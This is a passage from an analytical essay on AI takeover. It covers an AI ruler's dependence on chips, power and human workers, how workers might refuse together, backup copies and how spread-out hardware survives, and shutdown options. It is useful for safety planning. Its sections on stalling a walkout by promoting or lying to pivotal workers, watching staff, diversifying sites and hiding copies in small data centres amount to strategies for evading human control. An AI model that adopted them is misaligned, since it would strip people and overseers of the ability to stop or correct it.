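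Software could avoid much of this loss by combining working chips from different servers. Cao and colleagues did something similar because their GPUs were old and had little memory. They could spread a 70-billion-parameter model over as many as 80 GPUs, each of which ran about one layer and passed the result to the next. The model ran far more slowly than on new hardware, but an AI trying to survive might accept that.

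The formula also wrongly assumes that every chip is equally likely to fail. In the Lablup cluster, 3 of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators took a server out of use. If the worst machines fail first, the rest will last longer than the formula predicts, at least until they start to wear out.

Software already does some of the technicians' work. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a platform with about 2,000 AI chips that used software to recover from most hardware faults automatically, and the share of its chips available rose from 86.3% to 98.3% within six months. But physical repairs still had to wait for an outside company. Cui (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, estimates that large systems would need 5% to 20% more hardware than they use to cover for GPUs that are out of action. An AI that expected to lose its technicians could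 buy a much larger reserve. At a failure rate of 9% a year, it could start with 1.6 million chips and still have about a million after five years.

### Why the power would fail first

All of this assumes the chips have electricity. A grid has to match supply and demand from second to second, and power stations disconnect automatically if the two drift too far apart. Coal and gas have to keep arriving, and crews have to repair lines after storms. A data centre that loses the grid can switch to batteries and diesel generators, but without deliveries its fuel will usually run out within days.

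In an online discussion about whether AI could survive without civilisation, one participant expected unattended power grids to collapse within days, leaving an AI that relied on them without power in two weeks at most. The participant also thought that robots and solar-powered chips would break down within weeks or months without modern industry. These are one person's estimates, and some dams and wind farms might keep running for longer. But at a failure rate of 9% a year, a cluster would lose only about 0.4% of its chips in two weeks, so even if the grid lasted several times longer, nearly all the chips would still work when the power failed.

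Another participant disagreed about the solar-powered chips, and described a scenario in which everyone has died and one very intelligent AI is left running on a chip attached to a solar panel, with two remotely operated robots. Solar panels can last thirty years and GPUs possibly decades. The robots could repair each other, collect panels and chips from abandoned houses and data centres, and start up more copies of the AI. The first participant, who had been thinking of an AI that depended on the grid, then agreed that this one could rebuild supply chains, although painfully slowly.

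Switching to solar power would be slow, partly because modern chips use so much electricity. Suppose a chip draws 700 watts all day, which is 16.8 kilowatt-hours, and a 400-watt panel gets the equivalent of four hours of full sunshine, which yields 1.6 kilowatt-hours. The chip needs more than ten panels, plus batteries for the night. A million chips would need more than ten million panels, and robots would have to collect and wire them all. So an AI that lost the grid could perhaps keep a few copies running, but not nearly as many as it would need to govern a country.

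The second participant also argued that an AI could make chips more simply than people do, using electron-beam lithography, which draws a chip's pattern directly with a beam of electrons. This method is far too slow for today's industry, but the machines are much easier to build than the most advanced lithography machines in use, and an AI in no hurry could fill warehouses with them. If that is right, the number of people in today's supply chain partly reflects demand for cheap chips made quickly, and is a weaker guide to what an AI would need to survive.

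How long the AI has to rebuild therefore depends on why the people have gone. If they are dead, it can spend decades rebuilding, but if they have only stopped working for it, they are unlikely to leave its robots alone for that long.

### Counting the people over time

Cotra would like somebody to map every step of AI production, work out how many people are needed to sustain an AI population of millions, and track that number from year to year. The number would have to be for a fixed amount of AI, because otherwise it could rise as companies built more data centres, even if each one needed fewer people. Company headcounts wouldn't be enough to work it out. TSMC's fell by 8% in 2025, which could mean that machines had replaced people or that the company had changed whom it counts.

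A few years of this data could help settle the disagreement about dates. Suppose that AI now needs 20 million people. Getting down to 1,000 means halving that number about 14 times. The number would have to halve roughly every eight months to get there in Cotra's ten years, or every three and a half years to get there in Lee's fifty. These two paths would be easy to tell apart by 2030.

The early trend could be misleading, though, because if Lee is right about the last 1% of each job, the number might fall quickly to about 200,000 and then stay there for decades. It would help to track the jobs that are hardest to automate separately, and to record how long it takes to train a replacement for each.

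The number of people AI needs would also show how the risk was changing. Cotra thinks it matters a lot for takeover whether AI needs a million people or a thousand, because if it needs only a thousand, it might rely on a small group of people it had coerced or who had willingly changed sides. A thousand people could agree to stop work more easily than twenty million could, and each would be harder to do without. But an AI could also afford to pay a thousand people enormous salaries, or put a guard outside each of their homes.

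## Whether the people an AI needs could refuse together

If an AI relied on people, they could in principle stop it, whether there were a thousand of them or twenty million. Cotra and Lee imagined an AI directing such people through cameras and earpieces. Lee thought this would work only with "willing human bodies", and he hoped people wouldn't put up with it.

He didn't say what would stop them from putting up with it. People put up with a lot when anyone who refused alone would lose their job and change nothing, so his hope depends on whether they could refuse together.

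### What a joint refusal needs

Workers can't refuse to serve an AI unless they know they are serving one. The staff who look after the escaped system's servers don't know what is on them. An AI giving instructions through an earpiece could claim to be a human supervisor, and a copper miner in Chile may never find out whose chips the copper goes into. An AI can pay people like these, so it doesn't need to win their loyalty.

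They also have to expect others to join them, since a single electrician who walks out loses her job and the AI carries on.

Strikers then have to survive the stoppage. If the AI runs the food supply, like the one in the city, they need another source of food. Erica Chenoweth points out in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that movements from Indian independence to Poland's Solidarity became stronger when they built their own institutions. During the Covid-19 pandemic, volunteer networks in New York, Boston and other American cities raised emergency money and ran errands. When protests against racism began in 2020, many of these networks immediately started collecting for bail funds.

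Finally, the workers have to be hard to replace. If anyone can learn the job in a morning, a walkout stops the work only until the AI finds other people to do it.

The cameras and earpieces make most of this harder, because the AI can use them to decide what workers hear, to watch them organise and to train their replacements. They do less to stop people from storing food.

### How a walkout can stall

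A group that meets all these conditions except the second may do nothing, even though most of its members want to act. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, explained this by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must have acted before that person will. A person joins once she expects to gain more than she loses by joining, so her threshold reflects fear as well as conviction. Granovetter expected untenured teachers to have higher thresholds for striking than tenured ones.

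His main example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has a threshold of 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the second, and the two of them bring in the third, until all 100 are rioting. Now suppose the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead. The first person breaks a window and nobody joins him, so changing one person's threshold by 1 cuts the number of rioters from 100 to one.

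If $F(x)$ is the share of the group with a threshold of $x$ or less, and $r_t$ is the share who have acted by step $t$, then

$$r_{t+1} = F(r_t)$$

and the process stops when another step adds nobody.

A power station with 100 staff, which needs 60 of them to keep running, might have these thresholds:

- 5 people would walk out on their own
- 10 would follow once 5 had left
- 30 would follow once 15 had left
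- 55 would follow once 45 had left.

The walkout grows from 5 to 15, then to 45, which is enough to shut the station, and then to 100. But suppose the AI promotes one of the ten people who would have followed the first 5, and that person, who now has more to lose, will wait until 15 others have left. The walkout then stalls at 14. That one promotion keeps the other 86 people at work and the station running. An AI that had watched and listened to the staff for years might be able to pick the right person to promote.

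Granovetter warned against inferring what individuals want from what the group does. Someone who saw 14 people walk out and 86 stay would probably make the serious mistake of concluding that most of the staff were content.

The staff could get past the gap by all leaving at once. Each would then see 99 others outside, more than anybody's threshold, so nobody would have a reason to go back. A strike ballot can achieve this, because everyone learns from it how many others will leave before anyone has to go first. The AI would therefore have a reason to stop the staff from finding out how many of them would leave. It could also tell each of them through the earpiece that everyone else was still working. If they believed it, only the five who would leave anyway would go.

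Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, found that walkouts like this one stall less easily if people don't follow their thresholds exactly. They gave each person a probability of acting,

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{m(T - L)}}$$

where $T$ is the person's threshold, $L$ is the share who have already acted (both as percentages) and $m$ measures how strictly people keep to their thresholds. With $m = 0.2$, one of the values they used, a worker who is waiting for 15 others has a 45% chance of leaving when 14 have left. The power station has 31 people in that position, so about 14 of them would leave at the next step, and the walkout would probably go on until the station shut.

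In their simulations, a little randomness could start a cascade in a group where nobody was ready to go first, and its effects were much stronger in larger groups. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that millions of workers would refuse. But both papers use hypothetical crowds, and a real employer may notice the first 14 and act before others join them.

### How often people have brought down human rulers

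Past campaigns to overthrow governments, drive out occupiers or win independence give some idea of how often collective refusal succeeds. Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) compared 323 of them from 1900 to 2006 in *Why Civil Resistance Works*. They counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its aim within two years of ending and had a noticeable effect on the outcome. Nonviolent campaigns, which relied on methods such as strikes, boycotts and protests, succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 26% for violent ones.

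Other researchers dispute whether nonviolence explains that gap, but the 53% success rate matters more here, because it shows that unarmed people have often removed rulers who had armies. The figure probably overstates their chances, since, as Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge, the data leave out campaigns that governments crushed at the start. An AI might crush most refusals that early.

The success rate of nonviolent campaigns has also fallen. In a later count of 565 finished campaigns, Chenoweth found that 51% of the nonviolent ones had succeeded since 1900, but under 34% since 2010. *Updating Nonviolent Campaigns*, which introduces a newer version of the data, dates the decline from 2001. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab reports that mass movements demanding democracy have lost about 90% of the time since 2010, though it appears to be counting different movements.

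Chenoweth mainly blames changes in the movements. In the 1990s, the average campaign involved 2.7% of a country's population at its peak, compared with only 1.3% after 2010. Movements also came to rely on marches, which are easier to arrange than strikes but put less pressure on a government, and they organised online, where governments could watch them. If Chenoweth is right, withholding labour may work as well as before, but people have been doing it less.

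Iran in 1978 is an example of how much a small group of essential workers can do. Mass demonstrations against the Shah began in January, but he was still in power in the autumn, when 37,000 oil workers went on strike. The strike cut production from 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million and cost the government about $60 million a day, according to Time's *A grim week of strikes, slowdowns and lingering discontent*. The strikers were about 1% of Iran's workers, who numbered 3.54 million according to Weekly Worker's *The Imam, the strikers and the black, black oil*. In December, just as the state oil company was beginning to restore normal production, a new slowdown cut it by another 2 million barrels a day, The Harvard Crimson (1978) reported. The Shah left the country in January 1979, and his government fell in February.

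Protesters were in the streets throughout the oil workers' strike, so it is hard to know what the strike would have achieved on its own.

Iranian oil workers struck again in June 2021, this time more than 60,000 of them. The Ecologist's *Oil workers strike in Iran* describes it as the biggest such action since the revolution. The government survived, and the newly elected president, Ebrahim Raisi, took office that summer as planned. However, the strikers wanted better pay and contracts, so the strike is weak evidence of what would have happened if they had tried to bring the government down. It does suggest that people with the power to stop a ruler may use it to seek higher pay, which an AI could easily afford.

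In February 2020, hospital workers in Hong Kong went on strike to make the government close the border with mainland China and keep Covid-19 out. The government closed all but three of its checkpoints, which Chenoweth presents as proof of what essential workers can do. But Beijing imposed a national-security law on Hong Kong that summer, which shows that a ruler can grant essential workers' demands and stay in power.

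### How an AI ruler would differ

An AI would have some advantages over the Shah, whose secret police had to sleep and could listen to only a limited number of conversations. An AI could watch every camera day and night, notice that two electricians had started having lunch with a third, and transfer one of them before anybody had mentioned a strike. If workers organised through their earpieces, the AI could listen in, because the earpieces would be its own equipment.

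Stephan and Chenoweth also mention that resisters may have less leverage over opponents who differ from them in culture, religion or language. An AI would differ from its workers more than any foreign occupier does, and seeing them suffer might not affect it at all.

But the AI would be just as different from its guards. Soldiers have stood by kings out of family loyalty, patriotism or faith. An AI has no family, country or religion, so it would have to keep its soldiers loyal through pay, fear and gratitude for any good it had done. A soldier whom it ordered to shoot striking electricians would have much more in common with the electricians than with the AI. In Stephan and Chenoweth's data on governments that used force against a campaign, large-scale defections by the security forces more than quadrupled the campaign's chances of success.

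The AI could avoid a joint refusal by ruling through a human president. The soldiers would then think they were serving their country, and the electricians might not know whom they were working for. The AI could also replace the soldiers with robots, and would probably want to do so before replacing the electricians.

The surveillance seems likely to be the most important of these differences. Guards who want to change sides, like workers who want to strike, need to know that others will join them, and the AI is watching the guards too.

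### Whether an AI could talk people out of refusing

There is now good evidence that AI can be very persuasive, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people exchanged typed messages with an AI or a human persuader without knowing which. In three of them, the persuaders tried to change people's views on British policies. On a 100-point scale, 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among people who started out opposed to a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

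In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, each person talked to the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 professional canvassers, or to an AI that discussed something unrelated. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. Compared with the unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence.

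These effects faded. About four and a half months later, people got another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it people gave. Among those who answered another opinion survey a median of ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

The fading of a conversation's effect is a smaller problem for an AI ruler than for a charity, because the ruler could talk to its workers every day. Nobody has yet established whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

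The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it did no better than debaters who had spent about eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them review their earlier conversations and see what the AI would have said instead. An AI speaking through an earpiece can talk only as fast as a worker can listen, so it might lose much of its advantage, although it would have the whole shift to talk.

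People were also bad at noticing false claims. They were about as likely to think their partner had made things up when many of the claims were inaccurate as when few were. The power station's staff might therefore believe an AI that falsely told them nobody else was leaving, at least until one of them checked with a colleague.

Still, giving a few pence to a popular charity is much easier than continuing to work for a ruler one hates. The persuaders were also strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI may have less of an advantage over people the listener knows and trusts. Workers usually hear about a strike from their workmates. It seems unlikely that an AI could talk a whole furious workforce out of striking, but it could probably win over some waverers, and one was enough at the power station.

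### When the AI needs only a few hundred people

Some arithmetic supports Cotra's worry about an AI that needs very few people. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would gladly work for an AI ruler whatever it did. Out of 8 billion people, that is 800,000 volunteers. An AI that needed 20 million workers would also depend on people who might refuse. But if it needed only 300, it would have more than 2,600 volunteers for each job, and it would make no difference if everyone else refused.

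A small workforce is easier to guard too. If an AI needs one overseer for every 20 workers, it needs a million overseers for 20 million workers, and the overseers could also refuse. Fifteen robots could oversee 300 workers on one site.

Unexpected walkouts are also rarer in a smaller workforce. Suppose each worker has one chance in 1,000 of walking out on any given day, whatever the others do. Among 20 million workers, about 20,000 would walk out every day, and some of them would probably set off a larger walkout. Among 300 workers, nobody would walk out on about three days in four, and the AI could give its full attention to anyone who did on the other days.

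A few hundred workers would have some advantages of their own. They could all know one another and vote in one room. If each had a skill that took ten years to learn, losing 50 of them might be enough to stop the AI. But the AI would have chosen the workers, and people chosen for their loyalty would be unlikely to use their position to help everyone else.

Refusal therefore looks most practical in between, when an AI depends on tens of thousands of skilled people in one industry, as the Shah did. They are few enough to organise and hard to replace, because volunteers would need the same skills. If one in 10,000 of the world's 22.6 million electricity workers would serve the AI whatever it did, it would have about 2,260 of them, far too few to replace 37,000 strikers. The earpieces would remove this protection, because an AI that could talk anyone through the job could recruit from all 8 billion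 people.

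## Backup copies, scattered hardware and what a shutdown would achieve

A strike by power workers, a storm or a missile could shut down an AI's data centres. An AI that expected this might first copy itself to other places. But the copies could survive even if the AI's rule ended, so the value of a backup depends on whether it preserves that rule or only the AI itself.

### What a copy preserves

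The weights are the easiest part of an AI system to save. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The drive needs no electricity and can sit in a drawer for years. People can't be sure they have destroyed all the drives unless they know how many there are.

A running copy is harder to save, because it also needs working chips, a power supply and someone to start it.

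An AI's power over other people is the hardest thing to save. When Germany invaded Norway in 1940, the king and his ministers escaped to London, where they could still meet, make decisions and use much of Norway's merchant fleet. But officials and police in Oslo now worked under the Germans. An AI with a thousand hidden copies could similarly survive but lose control of the ministries it had run, and making another thousand copies wouldn't restore that control.

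Suppose a missile destroys an AI ruler's main site on a Tuesday, and a loyal engineer starts a copy from a backup made the previous Friday. The copy has no record of what the AI ordered on Monday. It has to persuade the generals that it speaks for their old ruler, and anyone else who has the file can start a copy that sounds the same. The AI could have given its generals secret codes to tell the copies apart, but a general who is glad to be rid of the AI can ignore a correct code.

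### How much safety extra sites buy

Suppose an AI runs at $n$ sites, and each has a chance $p$ of failing during some crisis. If the failures have nothing to do with one another, the chance that all the sites fail is

$$p^n$$

With five sites and a 10% chance of failure at each, this is 0.1⁵ = 0.00001, or one in 100,000.

In practice, one event often stops several sites. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and a simple way to allow for it is to assume that a share $\beta$ of failures strikes every site at once. The chance of losing all the sites is then about

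$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^n$$

The first term is the chance of a shared failure, and the second is the chance that every site fails separately. If one failure in ten is shared, the probability of losing all five sites is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.09⁵, or about 0.01. This fairly small amount of sharing makes total loss about a thousand times more likely than it would be if all failures were independent.

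| Number of sites | Chance of losing all, no shared failures | Chance of losing all, one failure in ten shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.0% |

When sites share some causes of failure, a second site helps a lot, a third helps a little and the rest hardly help, because the risk of losing them all can't fall below $\beta p$. An AI with five sites would do better to make them less alike than to add more. If it cut $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01, perhaps by using separate power grids, its risk of losing everything would fall to about 0.1%, a level it could never reach by adding similar sites.

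The table also assumes that one surviving site is enough. One site may be enough to keep the AI running, but governing a country takes more computing. If the AI needs three of its five sites to govern, it loses that ability when any three fail. Even if the sites fail independently, the chance of losing at least three is about 0.9%, more than 800 times the chance of losing all five.

These sums understate the danger from an enemy, who would look for whatever the sites share and attack that.

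### What the sites have in common

Electricity is an obvious candidate. Of the 99 large AI data centres that the research organisation Epoch AI tracks, 15 are in Texas, and most of Texas is on its own grid, with few links to its neighbours. Northern Virginia has nearly 12% of the world's hyperscale capacity (the capacity of the very large data centres that cloud companies use), according to TechRadar's *The US is now home to 15 of the world's 20 biggest*. About 250 of the region's data centres are in Loudoun County.

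Loudoun is also a weak point for communications. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) cites an estimate that 50% to 70% of all internet traffic passed through the county's data centres in 2016. A disaster there could therefore cut off sites that still had power, as well as those it damaged.

Sites may also rely on the same chip supplier. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google has about a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022, and that three quarters of that share comes from chips Google designed. The other big cloud companies mainly use Nvidia chips, so a faulty update from Nvidia could disable many of their sites on the same day. A halt in deliveries would affect them much more slowly. Google's chips wouldn't be a fully separate backup, because TSMC makes both companies' chips.

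The same people may maintain several sites. Fifty data centres that are far apart are still not fully independent if their technicians all belong to one union.

Finally, identical copies of an AI share its weaknesses. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has found ways to trick every system it has tested into ignoring its safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. These tricks are getting harder to find. One took an expert 10 minutes to find, while another, on a model released six months later, took more than 7 hours. Getting a model to answer a forbidden question is much easier than getting an AI ruler to give up power. But if people did find a message that confused one copy of the ruler, it would probably confuse the others too.

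### Where the chips are and how few a copy needs

Epoch AI measures a data centre's computing power by how many H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would match it. It estimates that the largest AI data centre in late 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the power of 1,475,000 H100s. The next four together had the power of about 3.4 million. Epoch AI also found that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

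Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the computing power they use, so the company that trains a model is often not the one that could cut the electricity to the hardware running it.

Even so, nobody could turn off all AI by closing a short list of buildings. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that the 86 sites it then tracked held 44% of global AI computing. The rest is at sites that are older, smaller or harder to find. Epoch works from satellite pictures, permits and company statements, so its figures are approximate. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* reports that its estimate of a site's power capacity is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

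Running one copy of a model takes a tiny fraction of this hardware. AI companies rarely publish the size of their best models, so outsiders don't know exactly how many chips each one needs. But the commercial service that ran about 150 copies of various models typically used eight GPUs or fewer for each. At eight H100s per copy, Colossus 2 could run about 184,000 copies, and each could answer many people at once. If a frontier model needed 100 H100s instead, the site could still run nearly 15,000 copies.

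This makes it much easier to remove an AI from power than to wipe it out. Suppose a ruling AI has a million chips, enough for 125,000 copies at eight chips each, and people shut down 99.9% of them. The remaining 1,000 chips can still run 125 copies, so the AI survives. But if it needed tens of thousands of copies to run ministries, police forces and supply chains, it can no longer govern as it did.

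The 125 copies might grow back to 128,000, but they would have to double ten times. If they doubled every month, people would have ten months to find them or make it harder for them to get chips. A shutdown that misses a few copies therefore still gains time, although that time would help little if people spent it arguing about whether to turn everything back on.

### Whether a large population of AI systems could hide

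Holden Karnofsky's case for thinking that AI systems could protect themselves from shutdown begins with how many of them there might be. He assumed that it would take 10³⁰ calculations to train the first AI with human-level skills, and 10¹⁴ calculations a second to run it. The computers that trained it could then run it for

$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds}$$

which is about 300 million years. In other words, they could run some 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky then asked readers to suppose that the AI systems wanted to disempower humanity and were working together.

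He expected companies to put huge numbers of AI systems to work throughout the economy. If people discovered the systems' plans, they could attack the places that housed most of the servers. So the systems would first need a headquarters safe from shutdown, which they might get by recruiting human allies or misleading the company that ran them. The headquarters wouldn't have to stay hidden forever, because once it had enough weapons and allies, people might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

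Some of this is easier to check now than when he wrote it. Running 300 million copies at once would take 3 × 10²² calculations a second. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ at its theoretical best, so the copies would need at least 15 million H100s. *Largest AI Data Center*, a note by Epoch, puts the total sold by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 20.2 million. At Colossus 2's rate of power use, 15 million would draw nearly 13 gigawatts, which is more than New York City uses at its peak and too much to hide.

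Karnofsky didn't think all the copies would have to hide, though, and thought a fairly modest amount of safe property could be enough. If 0.5% of them hid, those 1.5 million copies would draw about 63 megawatts, and Epoch finds sites under 100 megawatts harder to spot. But his figure for running each copy was a tenth of the central estimate in the forecast he was using. With the central estimate, the same copies would draw about 630 megawatts, roughly the size of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, which Epoch tracks.

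He also considered a world where people restrict human-level AI to a small part of the available hardware. In some ways this worried him more, because a single AI that got free could rent or break into the spare chips and multiply, with little competition for them. There does seem to be plenty of hardware for such an AI to use. The median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) imply that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI together used the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025, about 30% of the total sold. Most of the other chips are presumably in use, but their owners may not check closely what each customer runs on them. This supply may also shrink, because Epoch AI thinks the leading laboratories could take a much larger share within a few years.

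A reader of Karnofsky's essay doubted that the AI systems would work together. If each pursued its goals single-mindedly, even a small difference between their goals might set them against each other, and people might be able to take advantage. Karnofsky replied that systems trained in very similar ways could well have a lot in common, or at least find it easier to cooperate with each other than with humans. He also compared the AI systems to rebels who keep quiet until they can act together. The reader also pointed out that humans might unite too, since almost everyone would lose from an AI takeover.

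Neither of them discussed who would maintain the headquarters. An AI that still depended on people could hide a headquarters from the army, but not from the people who worked there, unless they didn't know what it was for. The human allies Karnofsky describes could do this work, but then the AI's safety would depend on their loyalty. His argument gives convincing reason to doubt that people could hunt down every copy, but it is less convincing on whether an AI that needed outside help could go from hiding to ruling.

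### How well AI systems can copy themselves

The escaped system's durability depends partly on how well AI can spread without anyone's permission. The UK's AISI tests models on simplified versions of the tasks involved. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tests. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

AISI cautions that these models were still unlikely to succeed in the real world. They would have had to complete many steps without anybody noticing, and they did worse on the later steps. If an AI had a 60% chance of completing each of four independent steps, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time. AISI had also seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

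Other reviews have been similarly cautious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded in February that no current system could combine the abilities needed to escape human control and use them reliably over a long period in the real world. In October, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) compared two 2025 studies of replication, treating one as weak evidence that AI systems can replicate themselves and the other as weak evidence that they can't. The second study introduced AISI's tests, so the same tests have been used, without contradiction, both as a warning about fast progress and as evidence that models couldn't yet replicate themselves.

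In May 2026, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, published tests in which AI agents broke into one computer after another and launched working copies of themselves without human help. Palisade had made the computers vulnerable on purpose. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using AI agents than about AI getting out of control on its own.

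AISI's scores are for models that are now more than a year old. The best models have improved a great deal since, so it would be unwise to assume that today's models would still fail. But even perfect scores would have little bearing on the ruler with human staff, because it could order a data centre to run another copy.

### What it would cost to switch everything off

If copies of a hostile AI had spread around the world, people might consider attacking everything it could run on. Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, examined three ways to do this, chosen because the United States might be able to use them alone and at short notice. He assumed that the AI could survive without human maintainers, so withdrawing their labour wouldn't work.

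The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the pulse of energy damages electronics below. Each explosion would produce a strong enough pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150 explosions. Even then, it might not work, because data centres are in buildings, and windowless metal walls can weaken the pulse tenfold. Power grids and telephone networks would probably be damaged more than the AI's chips. Other nuclear powers might think they were under attack and fire back. Vermeer considers the option very unattractive in all but the most extreme circumstances.

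In theory, shutting down the internet would stop copies of the AI from spreading or communicating. It would also disrupt banks, emergency services, traffic control, armies and the control systems of power and water companies, and the people responding to the AI would have to coordinate without the internet. No single switch can turn it all off. There are more than 600 undersea cables, built or planned, and more than 1,000 exchanges where networks connect. The systems that help people find websites by name are easier to disable, but a clever AI could manage without the names. Vermeer adds that shutting down the internet would only contain the AI, and that people would still have to find and delete the copies.

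The third option is to fight the AI with other AI tools. One kind would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the hostile AI needed. A second kind would find and delete copies of the hostile AI. These tools would do less harm to ordinary infrastructure, and the second kind could use whole data centres while the hostile AI had only the computing power it could steal. But nobody has built such tools, and people might lose control of them as well. A built-in off switch would make the first kind safer for people, but the hostile AI could exploit it. The second kind might be too limited to win if people kept it under tight control.

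Vermeer thinks all three are unlikely to work reliably, and concludes that countries should plan together beforehand and concentrate on prevention. If people know which buildings to target, he suggests, cutting the power to one cluster of data centres or one region would probably be better than a nuclear pulse. This would still hurt the people who relied on those data centres, and OpenAI alone serves around a billion users.

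People would also have to know which AI was responsible. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to work out who was behind the attack. If they got this wrong, they might shut down the wrong company's data centres, or blame another country.

An AI that needed people would in one way be easier to stop than the one in Vermeer's study, because its workers could leave and let its machines break down. But the study assumes that the American government is still free to act against the AI, whereas the ruler with human staff already commands governments and armies. The officers who could launch the warheads and the officials who could order a power cut would be taking orders from the AI they wanted to stop. Their best chance of using these options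 would be to act before the AI had command.

### Whether a vulnerable ruler is still a ruler

None of this helps the AI ruler that runs on one site, which could lose everything to a single missile. It could still count as being in control, because it might hold power for longer than most presidents and prime ministers do. If an attack had a 10% chance of succeeding in any given year, the AI would last ten years on average.

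Human governments are vulnerable too. A bomb at the State of the Union address could kill the president, the cabinet and most of Congress, so the United States keeps one person in the line of succession away from it. This works because officials and soldiers already know whom to obey next, an advantage that the AI restarted by the loyal engineer lacked. If the government forgot to keep someone away one year, it would be running a serious risk, but nobody would say that it had lost control of the country.

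A weakness reduces an AI's control if somebody can use it to change what the AI does. Suppose a foreign general can destroy the AI's only site and threatens to do so if the AI starts a war. If the AI believes him, he has some control over its foreign policy, but none over its taxes unless he would also attack over those. His threat would be less believable if the site ran hospitals in his own country, or if the AI could retaliate. A saboteur who has hidden a bomb in the site's basement has no influence before the bomb goes off, because the AI doesn't know about it.

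The site's maintenance crew have the same kind of influence as the general, but only if they would actually be able to use the switch and the AI knows it.

How much safer the ruler with human staff is for having many sites depends on how separate they are. Suppose it has five, each with a 10% chance of failing in a given year, and half of that risk comes from something that would stop all five at once, such as a national strike. The chance of losing all five in a year is then about 5%, only half the risk for the ruler on one site, and a single site with a small and loyal crew might well be safer. Extra sites may help an AI keep command for longer, but they don't give it more control in the meantime.

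## How laws, reports and forecasts define loss of control and takeover

An AI might rule for ten years even if a single missile could destroy it. Whether that counts as loss of control or takeover depends on the wording of the law, safety report or forecasting question. Laws and reports mostly define loss of control, while forecasters more often ask about extinction or disempowerment. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public information, quotes an AI policy practitioner who called the term "poorly defined to date".

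### Five official wordings

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out how companies that sign it will manage the most serious risks from their general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Loss of control is one of four risks they must always consider. The Code defines this risk as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report defined loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". In the 2026 edition, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". The difference matters for an AI that depends on people. If everyone knows that a national strike would stop the AI but also starve several cities, the path to regaining control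 is clear but "extremely costly". The new wording covers this case, which the old wording arguably excludes. The old wording is still in use, for example in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

California's Senate Bill 53 became law in September 2025. The text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses the phrase "loss of control" without defining it. Developers of the largest models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These incidents include "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". Developers must also assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" will contribute to more than $1 billion of damage, or to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people,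 in a single incident.

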